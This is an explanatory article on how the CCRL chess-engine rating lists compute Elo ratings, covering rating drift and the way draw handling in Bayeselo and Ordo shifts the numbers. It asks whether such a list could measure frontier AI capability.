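# Can a chess-engine rating list such as CCRL measure the capability of frontier AI?

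## What does an Elo rating measure, and how is the CCRL list made?

The Elo rating system estimates the relative strength of players from the results of their games. The physicist Arpad Elo devised it for chess, and the United States Chess Federation adopted it in 1960, followed by the International Chess Federation (FIDE) in 1970. The difference between two players' ratings predicts the score of a match between them. Chess-playing programs, called engines, have their own Elo ratings, which hobbyists calculate from games between engines. One of the best-known collections of these ratings is the Computer Chess Rating Lists, or CCRL. On its main list, Stockfish, a free engine developed by volunteers, had a rating of about 3650 in November 2026. Magnus Carlsen, the top human on FIDE's December 2026 list, had 2804.

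Ratings like these appeal to people who want to track AI progress. A fixed set of test questions stops being useful once models answer nearly all of them, but a rating has no maximum, and CCRL places two decades of programs on one scale. Whether a similar list could do the same for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) depends first on what the ratings mean and how people produce them.

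### The formula

If player A's rating is d points above player B's, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal players expect 0.5 each. For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56 and E comes to 0.64, or 64 points from 100 games. A lead of 200 predicts 76 points from 100 games and a lead of 400 predicts 91. After that the score has little room left to grow: doubling the lead to 800 only raises it to 99. The formula predicts the score and nothing finer. Those 64 points could be 64 wins and 36 losses, or 28 wins and 72 draws.

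The Elo formula can also be used to calculate the rating difference d from a score E. Solving for d gives d = 400 × log10(E / (1 − E)), so an engine that scores 60 points in 100 games has performed about 70 rating points better than its opponent. Ratings are based only on these scores, and nobody inspects the moves or checks them against a correct answer.

The formula uses only the difference d between two ratings. Adding or subtracting 1,000 from every rating on a list changes none of the predictions, because the constant cancels. In May 2026, CCRL's list for fast games had Stockfish at 3792 and the engine Torch at 3785, which predicts a score of 51 to 49. Subtracting 1,000 from both gives 2792 and 2785, and the same predicted score. Stockfish would then have exactly the rating that Fabiano Caruana held on FIDE's list in December 2026, but this would not show that the two are equally strong.

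The zero point is therefore a convention. The usual way to set it is to give one player or level of play, called the anchor, a fixed rating and rate everyone else relative to it. For example, SCCT (2021), a hobbyist's engine list, fixed the engine Shredder 13 at 3275. Stockfish's developers note in their documentation that ratings from two groups of players can't be compared if the groups have different anchors.

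That applies to Stockfish and Carlsen. Given Stockfish's rating of 3650 and Carlsen's of 2804, the formula predicts that Carlsen would score less than one point in 100 games. The prediction may well be about right, but no games between them have tested it. In 2000 the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which has rated engines since 1984, calibrated its list with games against humans. Stockfish's developers say this has become almost impossible for a top engine, because a human would have to keep playing until they had a handful of draws and wins.

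### Running updates and whole-database fits

The formula turns ratings into predictions. Getting from results to ratings takes a further procedure, and human chess and engine chess use different ones.

For each new game, FIDE adds K × (S − E) to the player's existing rating, where S is the actual score, E is the expected score and K is a constant, 10 for the strongest players. If a 2600 player draws with a 2800 player, the lower-rated player scores 0.5 against an expected score of 0.24 and gains 2.6 points, while the opponent loses 2.6. FIDE does not revise earlier ratings. This method suits people, who improve and decline, because old results count for less as new ones arrive.

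A given version of an engine does not improve or decline, so there is no reason to give its older games less weight. Engine lists mostly use a whole-database fit, which finds the set of ratings that makes the results of all recorded games most probable, regardless of the order in which they were played. In its simplest form, the calculation starts from arbitrary ratings and calculates the total score those ratings predict for each engine against its opponents. It then raises the ratings of engines that scored more than predicted, lowers the ratings of those that scored less, and repeats until every engine's predicted total equals its actual total.

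Both procedures use the same statistical model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and Ernst Zermelo had applied to chess tournaments in 1929. The Bradley–Terry model assigns each player a positive strength s, and the probability that A beats B is s_A / (s_A + s_B). Writing each strength as 10^(R/400), where R is the rating, and dividing top and bottom by s_A gives the Elo formula above. The model assumes that one number per player is enough to predict every pairing. A running update adjusts ratings slightly after each game to correct for S − E, while a fit sets all the ratings at once so that each player's S − E sums to zero over their games.

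An invented example shows the difference. Engine A scores 64 points from 100 games against B, and B scores 64 from 100 against C. With C anchored at 3000, the fit puts B at 3100 and A at 3200. It predicts that A would score 76 from 100 against C, although the two have not yet played each other. They then play 100 games, and A scores only 70. No set of three ratings reproduces all three results exactly, so the new fit is a compromise that puts B at about 3083 and A at about 3166. B's rating has fallen by 17 points although B played no new games, whereas a running update would have left it unchanged.

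CCRL fits its ratings with Bayeselo, a program by the computer scientist Rémi Coulom that also accounts for White's first-move advantage and has a separate setting for draws. Refitting the whole record is routine. In the forum thread *CCRL 40/4 lists updated (28th July 2012)* (2012), a tester reports running Bayeselo on a complete CCRL database, then on only the matches between opponents within 100 points of each other.

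### How CCRL tests engines

The CCRL lists date from 2005, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists*. Volunteers run them, and the wiki's *CCRL* page describes these volunteers as enthusiasts who enjoy testing engines against each other. Graham Banks posts the group's news on the forum TalkChess. In *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, Banks (2026) thanked six active testers.

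CCRL produces several lists. The main one, 40/15, gives each engine 15 minutes for every 40 moves, and now also includes games at 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move. The Blitz list uses two minutes plus one second a move. Other lists cover chess variants, including Fischer random chess, which shuffles the pieces on the back rank at the start.

The testers own different computers, and a faster computer lets an engine look further ahead in the same time. CCRL's testing conditions therefore define the 15 minutes as time on an Intel i7-4770K, a desktop processor from 2013. Testers run Stockfish 10 on their own machines as a benchmark and scale the clock to match. Kirill Kryukov, who wrote the scripts that produce the lists, gave an example from an earlier version of the rule, which allowed 40 minutes for 40 moves and used an engine named Crafty as the benchmark. The reference machine finished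 the benchmark in 48 seconds. A machine that needed 55 seconds therefore got 40 × 55/48, or about 46 minutes, for 40 moves. The group's fastest machine at the time took 28 seconds, so it got about 23 minutes. The scaling is meant to let an engine search a comparable number of positions on any tester's machine. It doesn't cancel the benefit of extra processors, so an engine that can use four or eight of them keeps that advantage, and its rating reflects it.

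Other rules narrow what the games test. Engines may not think during the opponent's turn or use their own opening books, the stored sequences of good first moves that many engines come with. Instead, the tester supplies a general book, not tuned to any engine, with at most 12 moves for each side. All learning is off, so each program stays the same from game to game, which fitting ratings to the whole database assumes.

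Testers are much freer in choosing opponents, and they pick the engines that interest them and the format they like. The standard match is 30 games, and CCRL advises against pairing engines more than about 400 points apart. At that gap, the weaker engine's expected score is less than three points from 30 games, so a lucky draw or two would change the estimate substantially.

A new engine usually enters through a gauntlet, in which it plays a series of opponents. On 5 September 2026, Stockfish's developers released version 19, which gained up to 44 points over version 18 in their own tests. In an update the same day, Banks wrote that a Stockfish 19 gauntlet was starting and warned that ratings can fluctuate a lot in the early stages of testing.

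In May 2024, the CCRL 40/15 list covered 1,872,606 games by 3,814 programs, and 26 testers had contributed over the years, according to the list heading reproduced in Banks's *Caissa 1.18 64-bit 1CPU and 4CPU Gauntlets for CCRL 40/15*. The list counts different versions of an engine as separate programs, and the average program had played a little under 1,000 games.

### Reading the list

Every rating on the list has an error margin. Earlier rows quoted in the forum thread *ShahChess no. 1 on CCRL?* give an idea of the margin for the 3650 at the top of the 40/15 list. All are for engines on four processors. ShashChess, a modified Stockfish, had 3645 ± 23 from 358 games. Stockfish 17 had 3642 ± 13 from 1,524 games, and a Stockfish development version from June 2023 had 3642 ± 11 from 2,420. ShashChess was first, but both Stockfish ranges fall within its own, and its three-point lead is worth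 less than half a point in a 100-game match. The order of those rows is therefore very little evidence of which engine was strongest.

CCRL also prints a "likelihood of superiority", which Banks (2009), in *CCRL update (6th November 2009)*, explains as the percentage chance that an engine really is stronger than the one directly below it. On the Blitz list that CCRL (2026) computed on 16 May from 1,961,809 games, Stockfish 17.1 had a rating of 3792 ± 10 and Torch 3785 ± 14, with a likelihood of superiority of 83 per cent. That is decent evidence for Stockfish's first place, though well short of certainty, and the estimated difference in strength is very small.

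The same row allows a rough check of the formula. Stockfish scored 62.2 per cent over 3,086 games against opponents rated 76 points lower on average. The formula predicts 60.8 per cent for that lead. The two figures need not match exactly, because Bayeselo has its own way of treating draws and an average does not show how much the opponents' ratings vary.

Stockfish's figure depends a good deal on which list one opens:

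| CCRL list | Date | Stockfish's rating | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40/15 | November 2026 | about 3650 | 1 |
| Blitz | May 2026 | 3792 ± 10 (version 17.1) | 1 |
| Fischer random | September 2026 | 4093 ± 9 (version 18) | 2 |
| Chess324, another shuffled variant | September 2026 | 3829 ± 5 (version 18) | 1 |

Ratings can't be compared across lists, because each list comes from its own games and has its own zero point. Stockfish's rating is 440 points higher for Fischer random chess than for ordinary chess, but that doesn't mean it plays Fischer random chess better. The order of engines within a list can be compared, and there Stockfish has at most a thin lead. At Fischer random chess, the engine Reckless was eight points ahead of it, again within the margins of error. Nine months earlier, Banks's *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (27th December)* showed Torch ahead of Stockfish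 on both variant lists. It is fair to call Stockfish the strongest engine based on the 40/15 and Blitz lists, but debatable for the variants.

In his updates, Banks strongly advises readers to look at the many other rating lists for a more accurate picture of how an engine compares with others. One such list is the Chess Engines Grand Tournament, or CEGT, which also began in 2005. Schüle (2025), in *CEGT*, reported more than two million games on its 40/20 list and a rating of 3220 for the engine Lynx 1.11.0. CCRL's Blitz list rated the same version 3373, which is 153 points higher. Both ratings could still be right, because the margins of 14 points on either side cover only the luck of the games within one list, and a different zero point can shift a whole list by any amount.

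### What "fixed" can mean

People who propose a fixed Elo ranking as a measure of AI may mean one of two things. The first is a fixed procedure, with the same rules, reference hardware and software every year. CCRL comes fairly close to this, though it has revised the details. Its first reference machine was an AMD Athlon 64 3800+. In January 2007 CCRL replaced it with an Athlon X2 4600+ that had the same benchmark result, and it later moved to the Intel chip. It also replaced Crafty with Stockfish 10 as the benchmark and changed the time control from 40 moves in 40 minutes to 40 in 15, which allows roughly the same amount of computing on the newer processor.

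The other is that the numbers stay fixed, so a program rated 3400 this year is still rated 3400 in ten years, and 3400 still represents the same strength. CCRL doesn't guarantee this. It refits all the ratings in each new calculation, so an old engine's rating can change without the engine playing any new games, as B's did in the invented case. An exam with an answer key is fixed in this stronger sense. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, its score stays at 70 however well later models do.

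Stockfish takes a chess position and returns a move, and it cannot read text. It searches through possible continuations, discarding most of them early, and judges the positions it reaches with a neural network small enough to evaluate each one in under a microsecond. Frontier AI models are large networks trained on text, code and images, and people use them to write, program and answer questions, mostly in work that has no opponent and no final score. Stockfish's rating of 3650 therefore doesn't measure frontier AI, and frontier models have no place on the same scale. The rating method could carry over, though. Evaluators could set AI models against each other, record which one does better, and fit ratings to the results.

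## Do the ratings of unchanged engines drift over time?

Chess players use "inflation" for at least three things. Strictly, it means upward drift, in which a player's rating rises although the player has not changed. Downward drift is deflation. People also speak of inflation when the managers of a list shift all its ratings, and when the top of a list rises because the newest players are stronger. Only the last of these is progress in capability. The leader of CCRL's Fischer random list had 4090 points in December 2025, and a different engine led with 4101 in September 2026. We can't tell from those two numbers how much of the 11-point rise came from better play.

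Rating drift is easier to check for in engines than in people, because a given version of an engine plays equally well every year on the same hardware and settings. If its rating changes, the cause is chance in new games, the other engines on the list, or the people who run the list.

### Drift from running updates

When two players with the same K meet in a running update, one gains what the other loses. Suppose a junior gets a first rating of 1100 but already plays at the level of 1300. By the time the junior reaches 1300, the opponents have lost 200 points between them, though none of them plays any worse. They are now slightly underrated and take points from their own next opponents, which spreads the deflation. Ageing players have the opposite effect because their play declines before their ratings do, so they lose points to others. In *Why is there rating deflation on Lichess?*, a user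 describes both effects and guesses, without data, that deflation is stronger.

The Maia bots on Lichess, a free chess website, can serve as a test of rating drift. They are neural networks trained to imitate human players at different levels, and they do not learn from their games on the site. The Lichess user manmanmanmanmanman reported that three of them had each lost more than 100 points in three years. That would be a lot of deflation, but the user had judged it by eye from the rating graphs, and another user objected that ratings often swing by as much as 200 points within a few months. A third user suggested that the same people keep playing the bots and eventually learn to beat them, which could lower the bots' ratings without any general deflation on the site.

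Lichess puzzles also have ratings, based on how often people solve them, and the puzzles themselves don't change. saychess noticed in *Are Chess Improvers Causing a Lichess Tactic Rating Deflation?* that puzzle ratings seemed lower than in data from December 2021. The bots' ratings moved in the same direction, but neither observation is a careful measurement.

The evidence from FIDE is much better. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (2024), Jeff Sonas, a statistician who has advised FIDE since 2009, compared predicted with actual scores in five years of games at standard time controls. He reported that players with a 200-point advantage should score 76 per cent but scored 68. By the Elo formula, 68 per cent corresponds to a lead of only about 130 points. Players rated near 1000 scored 19 per cent against opponents rated near 1400, where FIDE's table predicts 8. Sonas found that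 between 1000 and 2000, differences in performance were only about 60 per cent of the differences in rating.

The ratings were too spread out, and Sonas traced this to the way FIDE calculated first ratings. From 2010 to 2013, newcomers who started between 1100 and 1199 gained 22 points on average in their next 15 games, so their first ratings were too low. Newcomers who started above 2000 lost points. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and 46 per cent of first ratings fell between 1600 and 1899. In later years the most common first ratings were between 1000 and 1199, and the gains and losses no longer cancelled out. Each month more underrated players joined and took points from everyone else. The effect was strongest among the lowest-rated players and took years to reach grandmasters, who mostly play each other. Sonas thought "downward expansion" was a more accurate name than "deflation".

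Juniors improve and older players decline, so underdogs would beat their predictions even in a healthy system. To account for this, Sonas (2023) repeated the analysis in a supplement to the proposal, using only players aged 20 to 38, whose results had matched their ratings on average. The ratings still had to be compressed by about 38 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for all ages. Sonas also found that the number of players rated above 2600 fell from 269 in November 2020 to 234 in October 2023. Such a fall would be expected if deflation had reached the top players, but it is weaker evidence because some of them may have got worse.

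FIDE corrected the ratings on 1 March 2024. According to FIDE, each rating below 2000 rose by 40 per cent of its distance from 2000, so a player on 1000 moved to 1400 and a player on 1500 to 1700. Chess.com reported in *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players* that about 350,000 people, or 85 per cent of the list, had ratings low enough to qualify. FIDE also raised the minimum rating to 1400 and added two imaginary draws against 1800-rated opponents to the calculation of a first rating, which pulls extreme first ratings towards the middle. Sonas had estimated that deflation had removed about 110 million points and that the correction would restore about 70 million of them.

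It may not have stopped the deflation. Vlad Ghita, writing as vladchess, found in *FIDE Ratings Revisited* that the average rating fell by about one point a month between March 2024 and June 2025. However, about 3,500 new players were joining each month, and weak newcomers lower the average even if no one else's rating changes. Sonas's comparison of predicted and actual scores would be a better test, since it doesn't depend on the number of beginners.

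Running updates do not always cause deflation. According to its *Ratings Meeting in Athens*, FIDE was hearing complaints about inflation before its 2012 congress. The computer scientist Ken Regan disagreed in a comment on Chess Daily News (2012). He had measured the errors in tournament games going back to the early 1970s and found that players with a given rating made moves of about the same quality throughout. This kind of check does not rely on game results. Drift can also differ between levels of the same list. FIDE's *Summary Report of QC Council Meeting* noted that the highest ratings were rising while those outside the top 100 were falling.

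### Shifts decided by a list's managers

FIDE's correction changed hundreds of thousands of ratings without any new games. Maintainers of engine lists have made similar changes, usually by subtracting a constant from every rating.

The Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) repeatedly lowered its whole rating list. It set the list's general level using several hundred games between computers and humans in serious tournaments. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, SSDF lowered the list by 49 points and then another 23 in 1985, roughly 20 in 1986, 3 in 1987, 18 in 1988, 70 in 1989 and 100 in 2000, for a total of about 280 points.

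*Physical Strength and Chess Expertise* (Sonas, 2003) quotes a statement by SSDF's chairman, Thoralf Karlsson, explaining the last cut. The list's rating level was based on 337 games against Swedish players from 1987 to 1991 and had not changed since 1991. By 2000 the best programs were clearly scoring worse against humans than their ratings implied. SSDF analysed about 100 newer games against humans with an average rating below 2400 and concluded that the list was about 100 points too high.

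Karlsson did not know why. Swedish ratings might differ from FIDE's, humans might have learned to play against computers, or ratings might spread too far apart when computers play only each other. Subtracting a constant can correct the level of the ratings but not their spread. If the spread was too wide, the subtraction brought the newest programs into line with humans but left the older ones rated too low.

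Sonas thought the gap between SSDF and human ratings was opening again by 2003. The top programs on the SSDF list were rated about 200 points above the top programs of three years earlier, but the performance of top computers against humans had risen by only 62 points between 1998–2000 and 2001–2003. This difference need not be drift, since the new programs may well have beaten the old ones by as much as the list predicted and still gained less against people.

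CCRL made its own 100-point cut in 2012, probably around the middle of May, since one of the first people to reply to the announcement had joined the forum on 15 May. When asked why, Banks replied in *CCRL live lists with 100 Elo reduction* that CCRL's ratings had been far higher than those of other lists and that the group wanted to bring them more into line. Adam Hair, another member of the group, said in the same thread that a majority of members had agreed, and that the cut was definitely not meant to improve statistical accuracy, which takes more games and fewer sources of error.

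The cut left CCRL further from CEGT, the other large engine list. A forum member in that exchange said CEGT had been about 50 points below CCRL. CEGT cut its own ratings by 200 at about the same time, so the gap grew to 150. Martin Sedlak, an engine author, complained that programmers work hard to get past a mark such as 2700 and then see every list drop by at least 100 points. Anyone who combines CCRL ratings from 2011 and 2013 without allowing for the cut will conclude that every engine got weaker.

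The discussion also produced two proposals for a new zero point, which would affect old engines very differently. Hair asked what people would think of rating the top engine 0, so that every other rating showed how far an engine was behind it. Unchanged engines would then, by design, lose points whenever a stronger engine appeared. The forum member michiguel preferred to fix the average rating of about 16 engines of widely different strengths, each with many games. Old ratings would then stay nearly still, and new engines would rise above them.

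Hair replied that CCRL already did something similar. It had set the average rating of 14 engines to match their average on the SSDF list of 24 November 2006. CCRL's rating level is therefore based, through SSDF, on those hundred or so games between humans and the computers of the late 1990s, with a further 100 points taken off in 2012.

### Does inflation apply to a whole-database fit?

The question came up again on TalkChess in January 2026, when De Billoëz (2026), in *Real engine ELO*, asked whether engine ratings were inflated, since Stockfish 17.1 had almost 3800 points on CCRL's Blitz list and about 3600 at the longer time control. John Kominek, who runs his own engine tests, answered that the lists rate separate pools of players and that neither was wrong. He added that "Inflation as a concept does not apply" to ratings fitted to a whole database of games. He considered inflation and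 deflation fair terms in human chess, because a running update adjusts old ratings and every newcomer brings in points of uncertain value.

Stefan Pohl, who compiles openings for engine tests, disagreed. Pohl wrote that computer ratings were well known to always inflate, at long time controls as well as short ones. As an example, Pohl recalled that the SSDF list had been lowered by 100 points perhaps twice in 20 years. Kominek replied with the full table of SSDF's cuts and pointed out that they dated from a time when people badly wanted computer ratings to match FIDE's.

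Kominek has the stronger argument. SSDF's cuts show that its managers wanted to match human ratings, not that an unchanged program's rating had risen by itself. The mechanism that Sonas found at FIDE is also absent when ratings are fitted to the whole database, because a new engine doesn't start with provisional points that others then win from it.

An unchanged engine's rating can still move when CCRL recalculates its ratings, even if the engine has played no new games. On the Fischer random list that CCRL computed on 10 October 2025, reproduced in *The latest CCRL update (22nd November 2025)* (2025), Torch v4 had 4089 points from 5,112 games. On 25 December, after CCRL had added 2,394 games by other engines, Torch had 4090 points from the same 5,112 games.

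A shift of one point is trivial, but the shifts could be larger and all in one direction if the formula is wrong in a consistent way. In the invented example of engines A, B and C, the new fit pulled all three ratings closer together, and Kominek has seen something like this in a real database. Versions of Stockfish up to 11 tended to spread the ratings out and later versions tended to squeeze them together, so the complete list was a compromise between the two. Kominek prefers to call this "compression and dilation" rather than inflation, because the distance between engines changes.

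### Twenty unchanged engines

CCRL's published lists allow a direct test of how much this matters. The Fischer random list that Banks posted in December 2025 and the top 55 that Banks posted in September 2026 have 20 engines in common in exactly the same version. These eight include the largest moves in both directions:

| Engine | December 2025 | September 2026 | Change | New games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
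| Torch v4 | 4090 ± 10 | 4081 ± 8 | −9 | 3,188 |
| Clover 9.1 | 4025 ± 12 | 4030 ± 8 | +5 | 3,508 |
| Dragon 3.3 | 3992 ± 8 | 3998 ± 6 | +6 | 4,103 |
| Ethereal 14.25 | 3968 ± 8 | 3971 ± 7 | +3 | 3,690 |
| SlowChess Blitz 2.9 | 3718 ± 6 | 3724 ± 5 | +6 | 1,462 |
| Wasp 7.00 | 3712 ± 11 | 3709 ± 9 | −3 | 1,302 |
| Minic 3.41 | 3693 ± 10 | 3702 ± 9 | +9 | 802 |
| pawn 4.0 | 3674 ± 14 | 3683 ± 11 | +9 | 830 |

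The other twelve changed by −2 to +7. Across all 20 engines, the median change was +3.5 and the mean was +3.3; 17 engines rose and three fell. No engine moved by more than its December margin of error.

The ratings did drift, but not by much. A lead of 3.5 rating points adds about half a point to the expected score in a 100-game match. Although 17 of the 20 ratings rose, this isn't strong evidence of inflation, because the 20 results are not independent. All the ratings come from one fit, and a slight change in the zero point can raise them all together without changing any prediction.

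Torch plays exactly as well as it did in December, but its rating fell while most of the others rose. Its totals on the two lists imply that it scored about 52 per cent in its new games, compared with the roughly 56 per cent expected from its December rating. Its opponents in these games were much stronger on average than its earlier ones. Luck would not usually produce so large a shortfall over 3,188 games, so the choice of opponents probably contributed.

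The ratings of newly listed engines can also change more. Stockfish 18 was rated 4103 ± 12 on the February list reproduced in *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026), and 4093 ± 9 by September. On CEGT's list, the ratings of the few engines that Schüle reported as updated in March 2026 had each changed by one point after more games, and those in Schüle's January report had changed by one or two.

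Real improvements between versions were often far larger than this drift. The engine pawnocchio rose from 3967 in version 1.8.1 to 4080 in version 2.0.1, and Devre gained 264 points between versions 6.0 and 7.0. Drift of a few points hardly affects such comparisons, but it matters more at the top, where gains are small. The top rating rose 11 points between the two lists, from 4090 for Torch to 4101 for Reckless 0.9.0. On the September list alone, Reckless is 20 points ahead of Torch, which is the better estimate of how far the top moved because both ratings come from the same fit and any shift in the zero point cancels out.

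However, nine months is a short time for a list that goes back two decades. If the median shift continued at the same pace, it would reach nearly 50 points in ten years, but we can't tell from two dates whether it will continue, stop or reverse. The sample is also narrow. CCRL shows only the best version of each engine on this list, so an engine drops out of the comparison as soon as its developer releases a stronger version. All 20 engines are in the top 55, which leaves out the hundreds of older and weaker programs whose games are also used in the fit. And during the test period, CCRL made no drastic change to this list comparable to the recalculation of January 2024 or the 2026 decision to restart the Chess324 list from scratch.

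## How do draws and the rating formula change the numbers?

In January 2024 CCRL recalculated its lists after changing its rating program's setting for how often two equal engines draw. Many of its weaker engines lost about 120 points, although the engines themselves had not changed. Strong engines now draw so often that the way a rating program counts draws affects ratings far more than the drift of a few points on the Fischer random list.

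### Why strong engines draw

A chess player can stand slightly worse for a whole game and still draw. Stockfish's evaluations show how wide this margin is. Its developers define an advantage of one pawn as a 50 per cent chance of beating an equal opponent, and they say a draw is almost certain when the evaluation is zero. In September 2026 the developer Robert Nurnberg refitted these probabilities to two million test games. His note appears in NCM's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), a results page from Next Chess Move, a website that tests new versions of Stockfish. The note gives a draw rate of 98.7 per cent when the evaluation is zero and about three quarters of the material is still on the board.

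Engines evaluate balanced openings at close to zero. To win from there, an engine has to build an advantage of roughly a pawn against an opponent that searches almost as deeply. Banks similarly replied to Barua (2024), in *Why is CCRL Outdated when it comes to Stockfish?*, that the leading engines search so deeply that they struggle to beat one another from the balanced openings that CCRL and CEGT use.

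On CCRL's May 2026 Blitz list, 45.9 per cent of games were draws. The engine Reckless drew 89.9 per cent of its games and Stockfish 17.1 drew 74.8 per cent, while engines rated around 2500 mostly drew between 20 and 30 per cent.

Each draw pulls a score towards 50 per cent and so shrinks the rating gap. Stockfish's documentation gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. This win is convincing, because if the engines were equal and each decisive game (one that somebody wins) were a coin toss, the first engine would win at least 19 of the 21 decisive games only about once in 9,000 matches. However, it scores only 19 + 79/2 = 58.5 points out of 100, which the Elo formula converts to a lead of 400 × log10(0.585/0.415), or about 60 points. Without the draws, it would score 19 out of 21 and its lead would be 400 × log10(19/2), or about 391 points.

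The draw rate also limits how large a lead can get. If 90 per cent of the games are draws and the stronger engine wins the rest, it scores 55 per cent and leads by 35 points. At 98 per cent draws, an engine that never loses can lead by only 7 points.

This compression is not easy to correct because it varies down the list. Between engines of similar strength, the ordinary lead is roughly the draw-free lead multiplied by the share of decisive games. If an engine wins 64 per cent of its decisive games against a rival, its draw-free lead is 100 points. With 25 per cent draws, typical of the lower part of CCRL's list, its ordinary lead is 74 points. With 90 per cent draws, it is 10. A small gap at the top can therefore reflect the same superiority in decisive games as a large gap further down.

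### How Bayeselo and Ordo count a draw

The Elo formula predicts only a score, whereas CCRL's program Bayeselo needs separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. It adds two numbers to the ratings: eloAdvantage for the benefit of playing White, and eloDraw for how common draws are. With F(x) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−x/400)), which is the Elo formula again, the probabilities are

P(White wins) = F(R_White − R_Black + eloAdvantage − eloDraw)

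P(Black wins) = F(R_Black − R_White − eloAdvantage − eloDraw)

P(draw) = 1 − P(White wins) − P(Black wins)

The formula calculates each side's chance of winning as if its opponent were eloDraw points stronger, and assigns the remaining probability to a draw. The defaults are 32.8 for eloAdvantage and 97.3 for eloDraw. Coulom's *Bayesian Elo Rating* explains that they came from 29,610 games in WBEC, a series of engine tournaments run by Leo Dijksman. With these values, the formula predicts that when two equal engines play, White wins 41 per cent of games, Black wins 32 per cent and 27 per cent are draws.

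Under these formulas, the probability of a draw equals the probability of a White win times the probability of a Black win, times a constant that depends only on eloDraw. So when Bayeselo calculates the ratings that best explain the results, one draw has the same influence as one win plus one loss. In ordinary Elo, two draws have that influence. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on the engine Komodo, described Bayeselo as in effect counting draws double, which compresses ratings most where draws are most common.

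Ordo, the main alternative to Bayeselo, stays closer to ordinary Elo. It also fits ratings to the whole database at once (Ballicora, 2015, *Ordo*), but without Bayeselo's double weight for draws. In *Ordo release (rating software, ELO-like)*, hgm quotes Coulom's observation that Ordo's method is mathematically the same as a maximum-likelihood fit when every game ends in a win or a loss. Draws are thus one of the main reasons the two programs can give different ratings for the same games.

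Bayeselo also starts with a prior, which is an assumption that players are probably close in strength. It puts a player 82 points ahead after one win, and 338 points ahead after ten wins out of ten. One user in *BayesianElo or Ordo ?* liked these cautious estimates and thought the prior explained the compressed ratings. Another replied that the compression came from draws and would remain after a million games.

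Adam Hair of CCRL had tested both explanations on the group's database in *Advantage for White; Bayeselo (to Rémi Coulom)*, a discussion with Coulom. In his results, the draw setting accounted for most of the compression. With the default settings, 1,392 points separated the top and bottom engines. Weakening the prior from 2 to 0.1 widened this range to 1,400. When Hair instead let Bayeselo estimate eloAdvantage and eloDraw from the games, eloDraw rose to 137.1 and the range widened to 1,498.

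### The recalculation of January 2024

Hair reported that CCRL would make the change, but in April 2023 CCRL was still using the defaults, and Kaufman asked why. Coulom's default values dated from around 2006, when engines were much weaker and drew less often. Kaufman suspected that they were part of the reason CCRL's lists seemed to show no progress at the top while CEGT's list, made with Ordo, showed some.

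Gabor Szots, a CCRL tester, said the testers would gladly use new values but didn't know how to get them because they couldn't understand the paper that described the procedure. Kaufman suggested a simpler method, which was to count the draws in matches between engines within about 25 points of each other and calculate eloDraw from them. Kaufman guessed from the draw rate on the Blitz list that the right value was between 150 and 160.

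When the discussion resumed the following January, Modern Times (2024), in *CCRL question re bayeselo*, used Ordo to estimate from the complete 40/15 database that equal opponents drew 49.59 per cent of their games. Szots then had Bayeselo estimate eloDraw from the same database and got 194, which also means that about half of games between equals are draws. Bayeselo's default value had assumed little more than a quarter. Bayeselo had a built-in option for estimating the value, and Modern Times wondered why it wasn't on by default.

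For the match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, Bayeselo's formula gives the winner a lead of 45 points if eloDraw is 97.3 and 66 points if it is 194. The ordinary Elo formula gives 60. The Bayeselo figures exclude the effects of the prior, White's advantage and any rescaling by the program.

CCRL updated all its lists that week and announced that the range of ratings had expanded and was now similar to Ordo's. Marcel Vanthoor, who writes the engine Rustic, had not seen the announcement. On 18 January, Vanthoor (2024), in *CCRL rating list*, asked what had happened to the Blitz list. He had expected the current version of Rustic to be rated about 2170, but now expected about 2050. Engines below 2400 had lost more than 100 points, those around 2900 to 3000 had lost much less, and Stockfish seemed to have gained about 50. If these figures are right, the gap between Rustic and Stockfish grew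 by about 170 points although neither engine had changed. Shortly before, the weaker engines had gained about 70 points when CCRL removed games played at old time controls.

Kaufman welcomed the new values because they brought the total range closer to that of ordinary Elo. They did not change the double weight of draws, so he expected the top of the list to remain compressed and the bottom to be too spread out. On the Chess324 list, by contrast, Modern Times found that the same update compressed the ratings slightly. Kaufman thought White's advantage was the important setting there, since the list's draw rate was fairly normal.

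A single value of eloDraw can't suit a whole list. In *Advantage for White; Bayeselo (to Rémi Coulom)*, Edmund fitted the formula to 394,860 CCRL games and found that the best value rose steadily with the strength of the players. It was about 52 for pairs of engines with an average rating of 1945, and about 180 for pairs averaging 3280. Bayeselo uses the same value for every pair, so it predicts the same draw rate for two engines rated 1900 as for two rated 3600. Hair warned in *Ordo vs. Bayeselo* that estimating the values separately from each database makes rating differences from different databases much less comparable.

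The double weight probably doesn't fit engine games. In *Empirically 1 win + 1 loss ~ 2 draws*, Laskos used about 50,000 games to compare Bayeselo's rule with one under which two draws equal a win and a loss. A goodness-of-fit test gave a p-value of 0.0008 for Bayeselo's rule and 0.107 for the alternative. A p-value near zero means that the data would be very surprising if the rule were true. Daniel Shawul objected that Laskos had not calculated any ratings or checked how well they predicted new results, but agreed with the conclusion and said that earlier work with Coulom had also favoured the alternative for computer games. By then, Bayeselo offered three draw models.

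### Single games, game pairs and draw-free ratings

What counts as one result can change the numbers even more than the draw setting does. Next Chess Move tests every new Stockfish build against Stockfish 15. In 500 games, the build of 1 September 2026 won 223, lost 43 and drew 234. It therefore scored 68 per cent, which is a lead of 131 points.

The same games can also be scored in pairs. The engines play each opening twice with colours swapped, and the engine with the higher total wins the pair. Of the 250 pairs, the new build won 182, lost 5 and tied 63. It scored 213.5 out of 250, or 85.4 per cent, which is a lead of 307 rating points.

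The lead more than doubled because of how the build won its pairs. In 179 of the 182, it won one game and drew the other. Scored by single games, such a pair is worth 1.5 points out of 2, but scored as a pair it is a full win. Both methods can also leave out the ties, which gives four leads for the same 500 games:

| Method | Won | Tied | Lost | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single games | 223 | 234 | 43 | 131 |
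| Single games without draws | 223 | left out | 43 | 286 |
| Game pairs | 182 | 63 | 5 | 307 |
| Game pairs without ties | 182 | left out | 5 | 624 |

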